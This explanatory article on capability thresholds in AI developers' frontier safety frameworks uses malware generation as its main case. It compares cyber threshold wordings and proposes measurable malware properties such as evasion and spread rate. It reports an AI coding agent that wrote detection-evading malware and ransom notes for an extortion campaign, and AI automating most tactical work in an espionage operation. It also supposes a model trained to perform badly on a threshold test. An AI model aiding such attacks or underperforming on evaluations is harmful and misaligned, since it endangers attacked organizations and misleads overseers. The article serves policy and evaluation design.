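# Defining Thresholds for Dangerous AI Capabilities, with Malware Generation as the Main Case

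## What a capability threshold is

A capability threshold is a written statement of the level of dangerous ability at which an artificial intelligence (AI) model's developer must add stronger safeguards. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish their thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on severe risks that list the safeguards required at each threshold. These frameworks most often cover help with biological weapons, automated AI research and cyberattacks. Cyberattacks include the use of malware, which is software written to damage, spy on or take over computers against their owners' wishes. Writing malware is a narrow skill with a long record of real damage, and it overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, so it is a good example of how hard it is to define a threshold.

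### A conditional promise

A capability threshold is the X in a promise of the form "if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place". The developer holds back release or further development until those safeguards are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His X, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that the person would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. His Y requires the developer to release the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and to store the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. The weights need protection because anyone who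 holds them can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not deploy or keep the model.

A developer may therefore still release a model that has crossed a threshold, if its safeguards are good enough. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels (CCLs) and defines them by the harm a model might do "absent mitigation measures", according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of published frameworks by a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The deadline for safeguards also varies. OpenAI requires them before release for models at its High level, and already during development for models at the level above, Critical. The stricter rule makes sense because a thief can steal a model that its developer has not released.

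The conditional form is politically attractive because people who expect dangerous models soon and people who expect them never can accept the same promise. The doubters should expect it to require little beyond the testing. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) makes this case, provided that the tests are accurate. METR was not sure that anyone could build tests that catch early warning signs without constantly raising false alarms. According to METR, a threshold also needs protective measures matched to the danger, a testing procedure, a plan for what happens if a model crosses the line before the protections are ready, and a way for outsiders to check that the company kept its promise.

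### Where the practice comes from

METR, then called ARC Evals, worked out the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms, and its definition of the third level already used a comparison with what a search engine or textbook could provide. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, commits signatories to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, to explain how they chose them, and in the extreme not to develop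 or deploy a model. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks, nine of them with capability thresholds. The practice has begun to enter law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds, and signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable risk tiers in terms of what models can do.

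A voluntary threshold is only as strong as the company's willingness to keep its promise to act on it, however carefully its experts have defined the capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready before the next level. In February 2026 the company replaced that policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead".

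### Four kinds of threshold

Developers and governments can also base thresholds on things other than capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, distinguishes four kinds of threshold in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). The table summarizes its comparison of them.

| Threshold | What it measures | How easy to measure | How closely it tracks harm |
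|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Computation used to train the model | Easy | Loosely: more computation has tended to bring more ability, of whatever kind |
| Capability | What the model can do, or help a person to do | Harder: needs good tests | More closely, but leaves out how people will use the model |
| Outcome | Whether the model would make a named harmful result possible | Hard: needs realistic and complete scenarios | Closely, if the scenarios are the right ones |
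| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | Hardest: no reliable estimates yet | Directly |

Compute thresholds appeal to lawmakers because they reduce to a single number. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and the US Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Any choice of number carries risks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers three thresholds relative to the most advanced models of its time. A threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> is the most cautious but may burden harmless models, one of 10<sup>25</sup> may come after dangerous abilities have already appeared, and one of 10<sup>26</sup> concerns models whose abilities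 are difficult to predict.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as better data and training methods produce more capable models with the same amount of compute. A small model with a harmful skill may then fall below the threshold and go unnoticed while evaluators test large models that lack the skill. Experts who answered the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) disagreed about how useful compute thresholds are. Some praised them because outsiders can easily verify them, while others warned that developers could game them. But they widely agreed that compute alone should not decide whether a system poses unacceptable risk.

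Risk thresholds have the opposite problem. Aviation regulators set limits of this sort, as a permitted probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they have decades of accident data and understand how aircraft fail. A comparable limit for cyberattacks might cap the yearly chance that a model contributes to an attack costing over a billion dollars. Checking a model against that limit would require estimating how many attackers would use the model, how much it would help each of them, and how quickly defenders would adapt. Each estimate is uncertain, and the errors multiply. Someone also has to decide what chance of a disaster is acceptable, and the Frontier Model Forum thinks many parties should decide this, not developers alone.

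With an outcome threshold, the developer names an intolerable outcome, describes threat scenarios that would lead to it, and assesses whether the model would uniquely enable one of them. Meta takes this approach. The advantage is that a scenario such as the compromise of a well-protected company network stays meaningful as models and techniques change. However, because the model must "uniquely" enable the scenario, the assessment depends heavily on what an attacker could already do without it.

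According to the Forum, capability thresholds became the most common kind because they are a compromise. They track harm better than compute does, developers can measure capabilities more easily than risk, and the thresholds can support a decision even while estimates of risk remain uncertain. This argument rests on the weaknesses of the alternatives, and the Forum acknowledges in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that capability thresholds are still difficult to implement and test. The Forum also speaks for the firms that write them. Of the six members whose cyber thresholds it lists there, five use capability thresholds and only Meta uses an outcome threshold. Still, the reasoning holds up for malware, because a tester can give a model a programming task and look at the result, whereas nobody can observe the probability of next year's worst cyberattack.

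In practice, these kinds of threshold work together. The Forum suggests using compute as a first filter, then comparing the new model with a reference model to see whether its relevant abilities have materially changed. A developer can also start from a limit on risk, work out what ability would breach it, and use that ability as the threshold in its daily decisions.

### Capabilities that are not general

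A non-general capability is a particular skill, such as writing malware or finding software flaws, that testers can specify and examine separately from a model's overall ability or the computation used to build it. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most advanced, has one "General Capability Threshold" and a separate set of "Hazardous Capability Thresholds". Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, likewise proposes six separate abilities as tripwires rather than one level of general intelligence.

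The main reason to set a separate threshold for a narrow skill is that a model's level of that skill can differ from its general ability. Developers choose what goes into training, so a smaller model trained on a lot of security material may be better than a larger one at attacking computers but worse at everything else. A threshold on general ability would miss the smaller model, and it would also catch models that are excellent at chemistry or law but mediocre at intrusion.

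Safeguards are also specific to particular capabilities. A filter that looks for requests about pathogens does not stop requests for malicious code, so a developer that knows only that its model is "very capable" does not know which protections to build. Overly broad restrictions are especially harmful in computer security, because defenders need the same skills as attackers, and whoever can find a flaw can also repair it. A threshold that specifies the dangerous skill lets the developer restrict that skill without restricting the model's other skills.

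A threshold that covers only malware may be too narrow. Malicious code harms nobody until someone gets it onto a machine that matters, and a model could stay below a malware threshold while giving decisive help with another part of an attack. The Frontier Model Forum treats malicious code generation as its own test domain, but it lists complex malware development as only one of five indicators that a model has crossed a cyber threshold, and it advises developers to consider the five together. Whether a separate malware threshold is worth having therefore depends on the part malware plays in an attack.

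### The parts of an attack

Computer attacks often begin with a vulnerability, a flaw in software or in the way someone has set it up. An exploit is code or a method that uses the flaw, usually to gain access that the attacker should not have. Malware is software that carries out the attacker's aims on the machine, for instance by copying files out or encrypting them for ransom. Exploits and malware are easily confused because one program often contains both, but they require different skills. Some malware needs no exploit, for example when an employee runs it by opening a malicious attachment.

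A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, so they have had zero days to do so. Once the software's maker learns of the flaw, it is no longer a zero-day, and the maker can issue a patch to correct it. Attackers can still use the flaw on any machine where the patch has not been installed. A hardened target is a system whose owners have closed the known ways in by installing patches promptly, requiring more than a password at login, and limiting what each account can reach. The term is inexact because, as the Forum notes, there is little agreement on what counts as best practice in security.

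Security specialists call the sequence of stages in an attack a kill chain. The best-known version, Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, has seven stages. The attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), prepares the malicious software (weaponisation), gets it to the victim (delivery), uses a flaw to run it (exploitation), gives it a lasting foothold (installation), controls it remotely (command and control), and finally does what the attack was for (actions on objectives). MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue kept by the American non-profit MITRE, is more detailed. It lists attackers' goals, called tactics, such as gaining higher privileges on a machine or moving from one machine to the next. Under each goal, it lists the techniques that real attackers have used to reach it.

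These schemes help a developer find the bottleneck, the step that stops most would-be attackers. A model that writes better malware changes little if most attackers fail at delivery, but it could change a great deal if they can get in but cannot write software that survives and spreads. Uplift measures this change as the improvement in an attacker's results, speed or costs over a stated baseline, which is what the attacker could do without the model.

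### NotPetya as a measure of severe harm

Frontier safety frameworks concern severe harm, which is easier to gauge with an example. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers study past catastrophes, and one of the two it names is NotPetya, a worm (malware that spreads between computers without human help) that struck on 27 June 2017. According to the *NotPetya (2017)* entry in the International cyber law interactive toolkit, it came in through an update to MeDoc, accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used for their taxes, and encrypted the hard drives of the Windows machines it reached. About 80% of the affected systems were Ukrainian, but it also crippled multinationals, including the drug company Merck, the delivery firm FedEx and the shipping line Maersk. Maersk said it had to spend up to $300 million replacing tens of thousands of computers and servers, Fortune (2018)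 reported, and Merck lost about $870 million. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion.

In February 2018 the British and American governments attributed the attack to Russia. The White House press secretary called it the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history (Axios, *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation*, 2018). Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that the worm had also infected Russian computers.

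NotPetya did all this without a zero-day. It spread partly through EternalBlue, an exploit possibly developed by the US National Security Agency, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked that April. Microsoft had released a patch for newer versions of Windows before the leak (Columbia SIPA, 2022). In May another worm, WannaCry, used the same exploit to infect up to 10,000 computers an hour and caused about $4 billion in losses. Millions of machines still lacked the patch afterwards.

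Nearly every company in the Forum's comparison treats the discovery of zero-days as a major marker of danger. NotPetya suggests that this marker can be too high, because a known flaw, a trusted delivery channel and capable malware were enough. The ability to write code that encrypts a disk would be far too low a marker, since ordinary criminals already have it and rarely cause a hundredth of the damage. NotPetya differed in how far and how fast it spread. Britain and the United States attribute it to a military service, so it doesn't show whether people without such training could do the same with a model's help.

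## How developers word their cyber thresholds

Whether a cyber threshold covers a model that helps someone build another NotPetya depends on how the developer words it. The wording should specify six things: who the attacker is, what the baseline is, how much the model helps, what kind of target is under attack, how much a human has to guide the model, and what the result is. Changing any of these can change whether a model crosses the threshold. A model that lets a beginner break into an unpatched home router may be no use to an expert attacking a well-defended bank, so if the wording omits the attacker or the target, two honest evaluators can disagree about the same model.

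### The wordings compared

The table breaks the cyber thresholds of seven developers into parts. The entries for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon follow the wording that the Frontier Model Forum recorded in January 2026. The entry for Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, follows its 2024 policy as quoted in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, University of California, Berkeley, 2026). Meta's entries come from version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the successor to its Frontier AI Framework. Anthropic's entry comes from version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025 and which the company has since replaced. A dash marks an empty slot.

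| Threshold | Attacker | Baseline | Help | Target | Human guidance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | — | Existing bottlenecks | Removes them | "Reasonably hardened" targets, or flaws of operational use | None: the model automates the work | Cyber operations on a larger scale |
| OpenAI, Critical | — | — | — | Many hardened critical systems, or hardened targets generally | None, or only a high-level goal | Working zero-day exploits, or novel attacks from start to finish |
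| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | — | — | "Sufficient uplift" | — | — | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | — | — | "Significantly enhance or automate" | — | Some or none | Sophisticated destructive attacks |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | — | What is feasible without frontier AI | Significantly less cost or time | Systems with security typical of their class | — | Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |
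| Meta, Cyber 2 | — | What is feasible without frontier AI | Significantly less cost or time | Popular software, with flaws that take expert teams a month or more to find | None: the model automates the work | Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |
| Microsoft, High | Low to medium skill | — | "Meaningful uplift" | Includes critical infrastructure | — | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
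| Microsoft, Critical | Low skill, or expert with ample resources | — | "Meaningful uplift" for the novice | Major vulnerabilities, or hardened targets for the expert | — | Exploited vulnerabilities, or novel attacks |
| Amazon | Moderate skill, such as undergraduate level | Other public research and tools | "Material uplift" | New, high-value vulnerabilities | The model automates exploitation | Vulnerabilities found and exploited |
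| Magic | Expert, or talented undergraduate | Cost without the model | Tenfold cost cut for the expert | Includes critical infrastructure | — | New zero-days, broken infrastructure or access to classified information |

Google DeepMind fills two of the six slots, and Amazon fills all of them. But a slot can be filled without narrowing the threshold. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has a threshold for powerful automated attacks on "unsecured or secured targets", which covers every target. Other developers had no cyber threshold when Jackson and colleagues made their comparison. xAI relied on a basic policy of refusing harmful requests, while Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risk without saying what level of ability would matter.

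Whether a developer joins its conditions with "and" or "or" also changes what a threshold covers. OpenAI joins the two conditions in each level with "or", so meeting either is enough. Amazon uses "and", so the model must help someone discover new vulnerabilities and also automate their exploitation. A model that automated a whole attack using only known flaws, as NotPetya did, could reach OpenAI's High level if its victims counted as reasonably hardened, but it would not reach Amazon's threshold.

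### Where malware appears

No developer in the table has a threshold for malware alone. Anthropic's version 2.2 and Microsoft's High level both give "complex malware" as an example, alongside chains of zero-day exploits, but neither company says what makes malware complex. Meta names a property that an evaluator could check. Its list of abilities that could enable the Cyber 1 outcome includes "Adaptive Malware Creation", the ability to develop malware that reliably evades commonly used detection products. The thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon and Magic do not mention malware, so skill at writing it counts only if it contributes to the attack or harm they describe.

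Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy attached fixed safeguards to its thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research, but set none for cyber operations, which it listed among abilities that needed more investigation and might need stronger protection. The Forum and Jackson et al. both list Anthropic's cyber passage among capability thresholds, which makes the commitment seem firmer than it was.

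Nothing in the current policy replaces this passage. In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0, which it calls a comprehensive rewrite. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems in a position to commit sabotage, and one concerns the automation of research in fields such as weapons development and AI itself. None concerns cyberattacks. Anthropic still assesses that risk, but under a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy California's Senate Bill 53 and which sorts models into tiers for cyber offence. The *Responsible Scaling Policy*, by contrast, is voluntary, and Anthropic describes it as its view of best practice.

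### Help for beginners and attacks without people

Most of these wordings are variations on two ideas. According to the Frontier Model Forum, frameworks have converged on "non-expert uplift", where a model significantly helps people with little security training carry out sophisticated attacks, and "autonomous cyberattack", where a model carries out an attack from start to finish without a person. Microsoft's High level is an example of the first, and OpenAI's Critical level is the clearest example of the second. Non-expert uplift is a concern because the need for expertise currently keeps most beginners from carrying out such attacks. Autonomy raises concerns about speed and scale, since a human operator gets tired and can attend to only so many targets, while copies of a model could work on many at once.

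A threshold for non-expert uplift means little unless it specifies an attacker and a baseline, because uplift is a comparison. A threshold for autonomous attack can leave out the attacker, because the person supplies only a goal, but it needs a precise target and a limit on human guidance. The details OpenAI leaves out at its Critical level therefore matter less than the baseline missing from Microsoft's High level.

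Neither idea covers an expert who becomes much more productive. The Forum acknowledges that frameworks generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although these may be able to do the most harm. Magic's threshold and half of Microsoft's Critical level are exceptions. The Forum suggests that such groups may gain less immediate value from AI tools and may pay more attention to international norms. The omission is still uncomfortable, because a group of this kind is thought to have made NotPetya. The Forum also leaves open how to add up small amounts of help. A model might not enable any single novice to carry out a major attack, yet still make thousands of novices slightly more successful, enough to overwhelm defenders.

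### Five faults

Jackson and colleagues find five faults in the industry's wordings: a preoccupation with novel threats, yes-or-no cut-offs, vague qualifiers, missing baselines and unclear scope.

On novelty, Jackson and colleagues complain that developers concentrate on spectacular, improbable attacks and may overlook common techniques that AI makes easier. The best evidence for this is a case from early 2025, reported by Anthropic's threat researchers. A criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organizations in a month. The agent scanned for ways in, stole login details, wrote malware that evaded detection, copied out data and wrote ransom notes demanding up to $500,000. The account mentions no zero-day, so the case would fall outside Amazon's threshold. Whether it reached Microsoft's High level would depend on what "highly disruptive" means. However, the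 same researchers reported in November 2025 that AI had carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign. Highly automated attacks are no longer so improbable that a threshold can ignore them and cover only more common ones. Jackson and colleagues would break each threshold into elements that a developer can monitor together and connect to several scenarios, which would cover both kinds of attack.

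A yes-or-no cut-off treats a model just below the line as safe and one just above it as dangerous. It also leaves out likelihood and gives no method for revising the verdict as evidence arrives. Jackson and colleagues propose using probabilities instead, as other fields of risk management do, and calculating them with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities. But developers still need a cut-off somewhere, because they have to decide whether to add safeguards before release. Having several levels, like Microsoft's four, can make the steps smaller.

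Developers could still specify how often a model must succeed. OpenAI's Critical level applies to a model that "can" develop exploits, without specifying whether one success in a thousand attempts is enough. If an attack succeeds 5% of the time and an attacker can make 50 independent attempts unnoticed, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92%. If the target is watched so closely that the first failure raises the alarm, the chance is 5%.

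Vague qualifiers are the most widespread fault. "Meaningful", "material", "significant" and "sufficient" all describe the amount of help, and no company in the table defines the one it uses. The Forum concedes that developers must therefore use their own judgement and that this makes thresholds hard to compare across companies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They work at SaferAI, an organization that rates companies' management of AI risks. Overall scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%, and no company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The scoring involves judgement, and it measures what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do but is the right measure for a question about wording.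 The finding is that outsiders can seldom predict a company's decision from its framework or tell afterwards whether it kept its commitments.

A threshold without a fixed baseline can miss a gradual increase in risk. Suppose that three successive models each cut the cost of finding a zero-day to a third of its previous level. Together they make zero-days 27 times cheaper to find, but no model comes near a tenfold cut compared with its predecessor. Jackson and colleagues warn that comparison with earlier AI systems can in this way make an intolerable risk look normal. Amazon's baseline is other publicly available research and tools, so it is open to this problem if "tools" includes rival models.

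Developers can keep a baseline fixed. In its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic compares a team using the new model with one in a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Meta first used the price of services on the black market as its baseline, but now asks what would be feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities". The new baseline does not shift as models spread, but it will become harder to check, because experts will increasingly have to imagine what an attack would cost in a world without frontier AI, whereas an investigator can look up a black-market price.

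The last fault on the list is unclear scope. A threshold might apply to the model alone or to the model as used by a particular person with particular tools. Jackson and colleagues ask whether a model that can automate attacks on hardened targets must do so for a novice or only for an expert. A company that tests without experts may underestimate how dangerous its model is. OpenAI's phrase "tool-augmented model" partly defines the scope by including tools. Meta assesses its models before applying safeguards, with the tools and supporting software available in the planned deployment. That scope is clear, but someone who downloads or steals a model's weights can add other tools.

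### The case for loose wording

Some of this vagueness is deliberate. Anthropic states that it is too early in AI's development to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. It prefers to require a strong argument for safety and leave the form open, though it admits that people may differ widely about what makes an argument good. Stelling and colleagues, who criticize discretionary language, grant that it may be pragmatic while the technical uncertainty lasts. The case for vague wording is stronger in security than in most fields because a precise description of a hardened network may be out of date within three years, as attackers find new flaws, defenders patch old ones, and advanced techniques become routine.

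Loose wording is also harder to game. If a company promises safeguards for any model that solves half the tasks in a named test, it can release a model that solves 49%, or leave the relevant material out of training while the model remains dangerous in ways that the test does not cover. "Meaningful uplift" has no exact cutoff that a company can stay just below. Legislators face a similar choice when they regulate driving. A duty to drive with reasonable care covers all reckless driving, including some that a speed limit permits, but it is harder to enforce because somebody has to judge what is reasonable.

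A court judges whether a driver has broken the law, but a developer usually judges for itself whether its model has crossed a threshold in its frontier safety framework, and it loses money if it decides that the model has. Reliance on expert judgement justifies loose wording only if the expert is free to give an unwelcome answer. The law may even encourage vagueness, because it gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer commitments that nobody can prove the company has broken. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

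### The thresholds with numbers

A few developers have put numbers in their thresholds. METR singles out Magic and xAI as relying far more than most companies on quantitative benchmarks. xAI's best-known figures, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, define a catastrophe rather than a model's ability. Magic's policy applies if the model cuts an expert's cost of discovering new zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure to a tenth or less. For example, if an expert team would normally spend $500,000 to find a certain kind of flaw, the model meets the threshold when the same search costs $50,000 or less.

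The tenfold figure adds clarity because people who disagree about it must disagree about costs, which they can investigate. It still needs a date for the original cost. It also needs a list of the flaws that count, because a tenfold saving on a minor flaw that an expert can find in an afternoon endangers nobody. Magic has a further condition, which is met if a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing would have "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. This condition defines the attacker and the budget precisely but leaves the probability vague.

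Meta's Cyber 2 scenario concerns vulnerabilities that would take teams of human experts "one month or more, on average, to find". This minimum search time excludes trivial flaws and avoids tying the threshold to any one test. But Meta does not give the size of the team, and the search time for a newly discovered flaw is hard to establish, because checking it would mean waiting a month while a second team searched without knowing the first team's result. Search time also doesn't measure danger, since a flaw may take months to find and affect very few machines. Meta limits the scenario to cases with large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, but it gives no figure for either.

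A threshold can also include a number for reliability. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample text for a hypothetical developer, which METR does not present as its own recommendation. The August 2025 version sets a threshold for models that can carry out damaging attacks by themselves at no more than the cost of human experts. The developer treats a model as having reached this threshold when it succeeds half the time on offensive security challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. The developer must be able to protect such a model's weights from most malicious attackers before creating it, and must verify outsiders' identities before they use its advanced attack abilities. This wording is the most testable of all because it uses challenges in place of real targets, but an eight-hour challenge may have no defenders.

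### A threshold with every slot filled

Microsoft's High level is a suitable one to rewrite because it names malware and leaves two slots empty. It covers meaningful uplift to a low- to medium-skilled actor's ability to carry out highly disruptive or destructive attacks. One version with all six slots filled, using figures chosen purely for illustration, would be:

> The model crosses this threshold if teams using it disable a test network at least 20 percentage points more often than similar teams using search engines, public security tools and the best AI models of 2023. Each team using the model has three computer science graduates with no experience of attacking computers, who can use it for up to four weeks and guide it as closely as they like. The test network is an isolated copy of a hospital's network, with 500 machines, two-step login, commercial malware detection and every patch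 installed within 30 days of its release. Disabling it means leaving at least half of the machines unusable for 24 hours.

If 10% of the comparison teams succeed, the model crosses the threshold when 30% of the teams using it do. The rewrite uses a difference in success rates because a ratio would not work if no comparison team succeeds, which is the most likely case. It does not limit human guidance because it tests whether beginners become dangerous, and a beginner who has to prompt the model at every step may still be dangerous. The baseline has a fixed date, so later models cannot raise it.

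Critics can dispute every figure in this version, which is an advantage over the original. They can argue that 20 points is too many, or that hospitals patch more slowly than this, and the developer has to answer. But this version covers fewer threats. A model that helped beginners to steal data, or to spread malware through a software update as NotPetya's makers did, could stay below the threshold. A developer could also train its model to perform badly on this kind of network.

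Keeping Microsoft's broad sentence and adding the measured one beneath it, as a sufficient but not necessary condition for safeguards, would fix both problems. A positive trial result would oblige the developer to act rather than explain the result away. After a negative result, the developer would still have to ask whether the model gave meaningful uplift in some other way. It could also still choose to act early.

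## What a malware threshold would measure

A threshold set at "can write malware" would be little use, because models could already do this years ago. Simple malicious programs are short, and criminals can already copy or buy them. *RedCode* (Guo, Liu et al., 2024) asked models for 160 harmful programs and had another model grade the code. GPT-4 scored 65%, and Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download, scored 75% when it could run and revise its code. If that ability required safeguards, almost every coding model released since would need them, and the threshold would not help a developer tell which models are dangerous.

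A tester can't always recognize malware from the code alone. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a script that encrypts someone's home directory. The owner can run it to protect their privacy, but a criminal can use it to demand a ransom. A useful threshold therefore has to specify measurable properties that separate the malware behind severe attacks from programs that anyone can get.

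### What attackers use models for

Records of misuse give some idea of which skills attackers want from a model. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches each account's activity to the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' methods. The most common use of Claude, Anthropic's model, was malware development, which 560 accounts (67%) attempted. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, or going from one machine to another inside a breached network.

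These accounts are not a representative sample of attackers. Anthropic's automated safeguards or investigators had to notice them, and Guru and colleagues then kept only those with enough detail to match against the catalogue. Attackers who hid their purpose well or used another company's model do not appear. The selection may also exaggerate the gap between the two uses, because a request for malware is easier to recognize than a request for help inside a network, which can look like routine administration. The malware development category is also broad enough to include scripts that only automate account management. A count of accounts does not show how well the malware worked, or whether the attackers could have written it without Claude.

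Malware development also did little to distinguish the most dangerous accounts. Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding up the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts, and lateral movement was the best marker of high risk among the techniques. The broad category that contains malware development was about equally common among the highest-risk and lowest-risk accounts. Some of this pattern is built into the score, since someone already inside a network is closer to doing harm.

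Skill made little difference to how many techniques an attacker used. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study that IT-Online reprinted, reports an average of about 16 techniques for the least skilled attackers and about 20 for the most skilled. This fits the idea that models let beginners attempt what used to require training. But the comparison does not include similar people working without Claude, so the small gap does not measure uplift.

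The number of techniques an attacker uses is a poor guide to danger. The group behind the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. Guru and colleagues still gave the group the maximum score of 100, because it had built a system in which Claude carried out one stage of the attack after another with little human help. A malware threshold should measure how good a model's programs are, because counting the kinds of malware it can write would run into the same problem.

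### Seven properties of malware

A tester can check whether a program works by running it on an isolated machine and recording which intended effects occur, such as marked files arriving on the tester's own server. Working malware is dangerous only if the effect is severe, as when it makes a hospital's computers unusable. Testers who read the code instead of running it may overrate the model. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, describe JAWS-Bench, a 2025 test in which coding agents accepted 61% of written requests for attack code, but only 27% of the attacks ran from start to finish. Running the code can also lead testers to underrate the model, because a program may crash over a missing component that any programmer could supply in minutes.

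Complexity is harder to define. The Frontier Model Forum treats help with "complex malware" as a warning sign but does not define the term. One way to measure complexity is to count the functions that must work together for an attack to succeed. A program would be dangerously complex if building it normally took a team of specialists. Lines of code would be easier to count but less reliable as a measure, because a model can pad a program and a short program that spreads may do more damage than a long one that doesn't.

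To measure evasion, a tester runs the program against a list of security products and counts how many fail to flag it. The danger is greatest when a program repeatedly gets past the products that important targets use, even after those products update. However, harmless code also goes unflagged, so a low detection rate is evidence of evasion only if the program works. Guo and colleagues submitted their models' programs to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, and it flagged at most 5.6% of any model's output. They took this as a sign that the programs were much less malicious than human-written malware. If tests had shown that the programs worked, the same low figure would be alarming. Evasion scores also go out of date quickly, because vendors learn to detect the samples they receive.

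Reliability on unfamiliar systems matters because an attacker seldom knows exactly how a victim's machines are set up. A tester can run one program on many machines with different software versions, languages and settings, and record the share on which it works. A program that works on most of an organization's computers without changes is far more dangerous than one that a programmer must adjust for each computer. This share is different from the model's success rate, which is the share of its programs that work. Suppose that only one in 20 programs from a model works, but that one works on 90% of machines. The model looks unreliable, but an attacker who can test the programs in private needs only the one that works. Laboratory machines can make a program look more reliable than it is, because they are often fresh installations that closely resemble each other.

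The key measure of spread is the average number of machines that each infected machine goes on to infect without human help. The infection grows if this average is above one. If it is three, the tenth round of infections adds 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049 machines, as long as the worm does not run out of targets. If it is 0.8, a single infection leads to only 1/(1 − 0.8), or five, infected machines in total on average. A program is dangerous if its average exceeds one on a network with ordinary defences. But the average depends on the network as well as the program, so a worm that spreads quickly among unpatched machines may not spread among patched ones. A small test network also runs out of machines before a fast worm's full speed can be measured.

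A tester can judge novelty by comparing a program's code and behaviour with collections of known malware. Behaviour that existing defences are not designed to stop is the main concern. New code alone proves little, because a model can rewrite an old program without changing what it does. Malware can also be dangerous without being novel, as NotPetya showed. Novelty is more useful as a check on the test itself, because reproducing a published program from training data doesn't show that a model can write one independently.

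The last property is how much expert time the model replaces. Testers can ask experts how long a program would take them to write, then compare that estimate with the time somebody needs with the model's help. Trials with human participants are better evidence. The danger is that a model could turn months of specialist work into days. But it may not speed up the work that takes attackers the most time. If writing the malware takes 40 of the 400 hours in an attack, a model that writes it instantly shortens the attack by only a tenth.

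### Tests of willingness and tests of ability

Most published malware tests measure whether a model agrees to help, so their refusal rates are evidence about its safeguards. A capability threshold concerns what the model could do without those safeguards.

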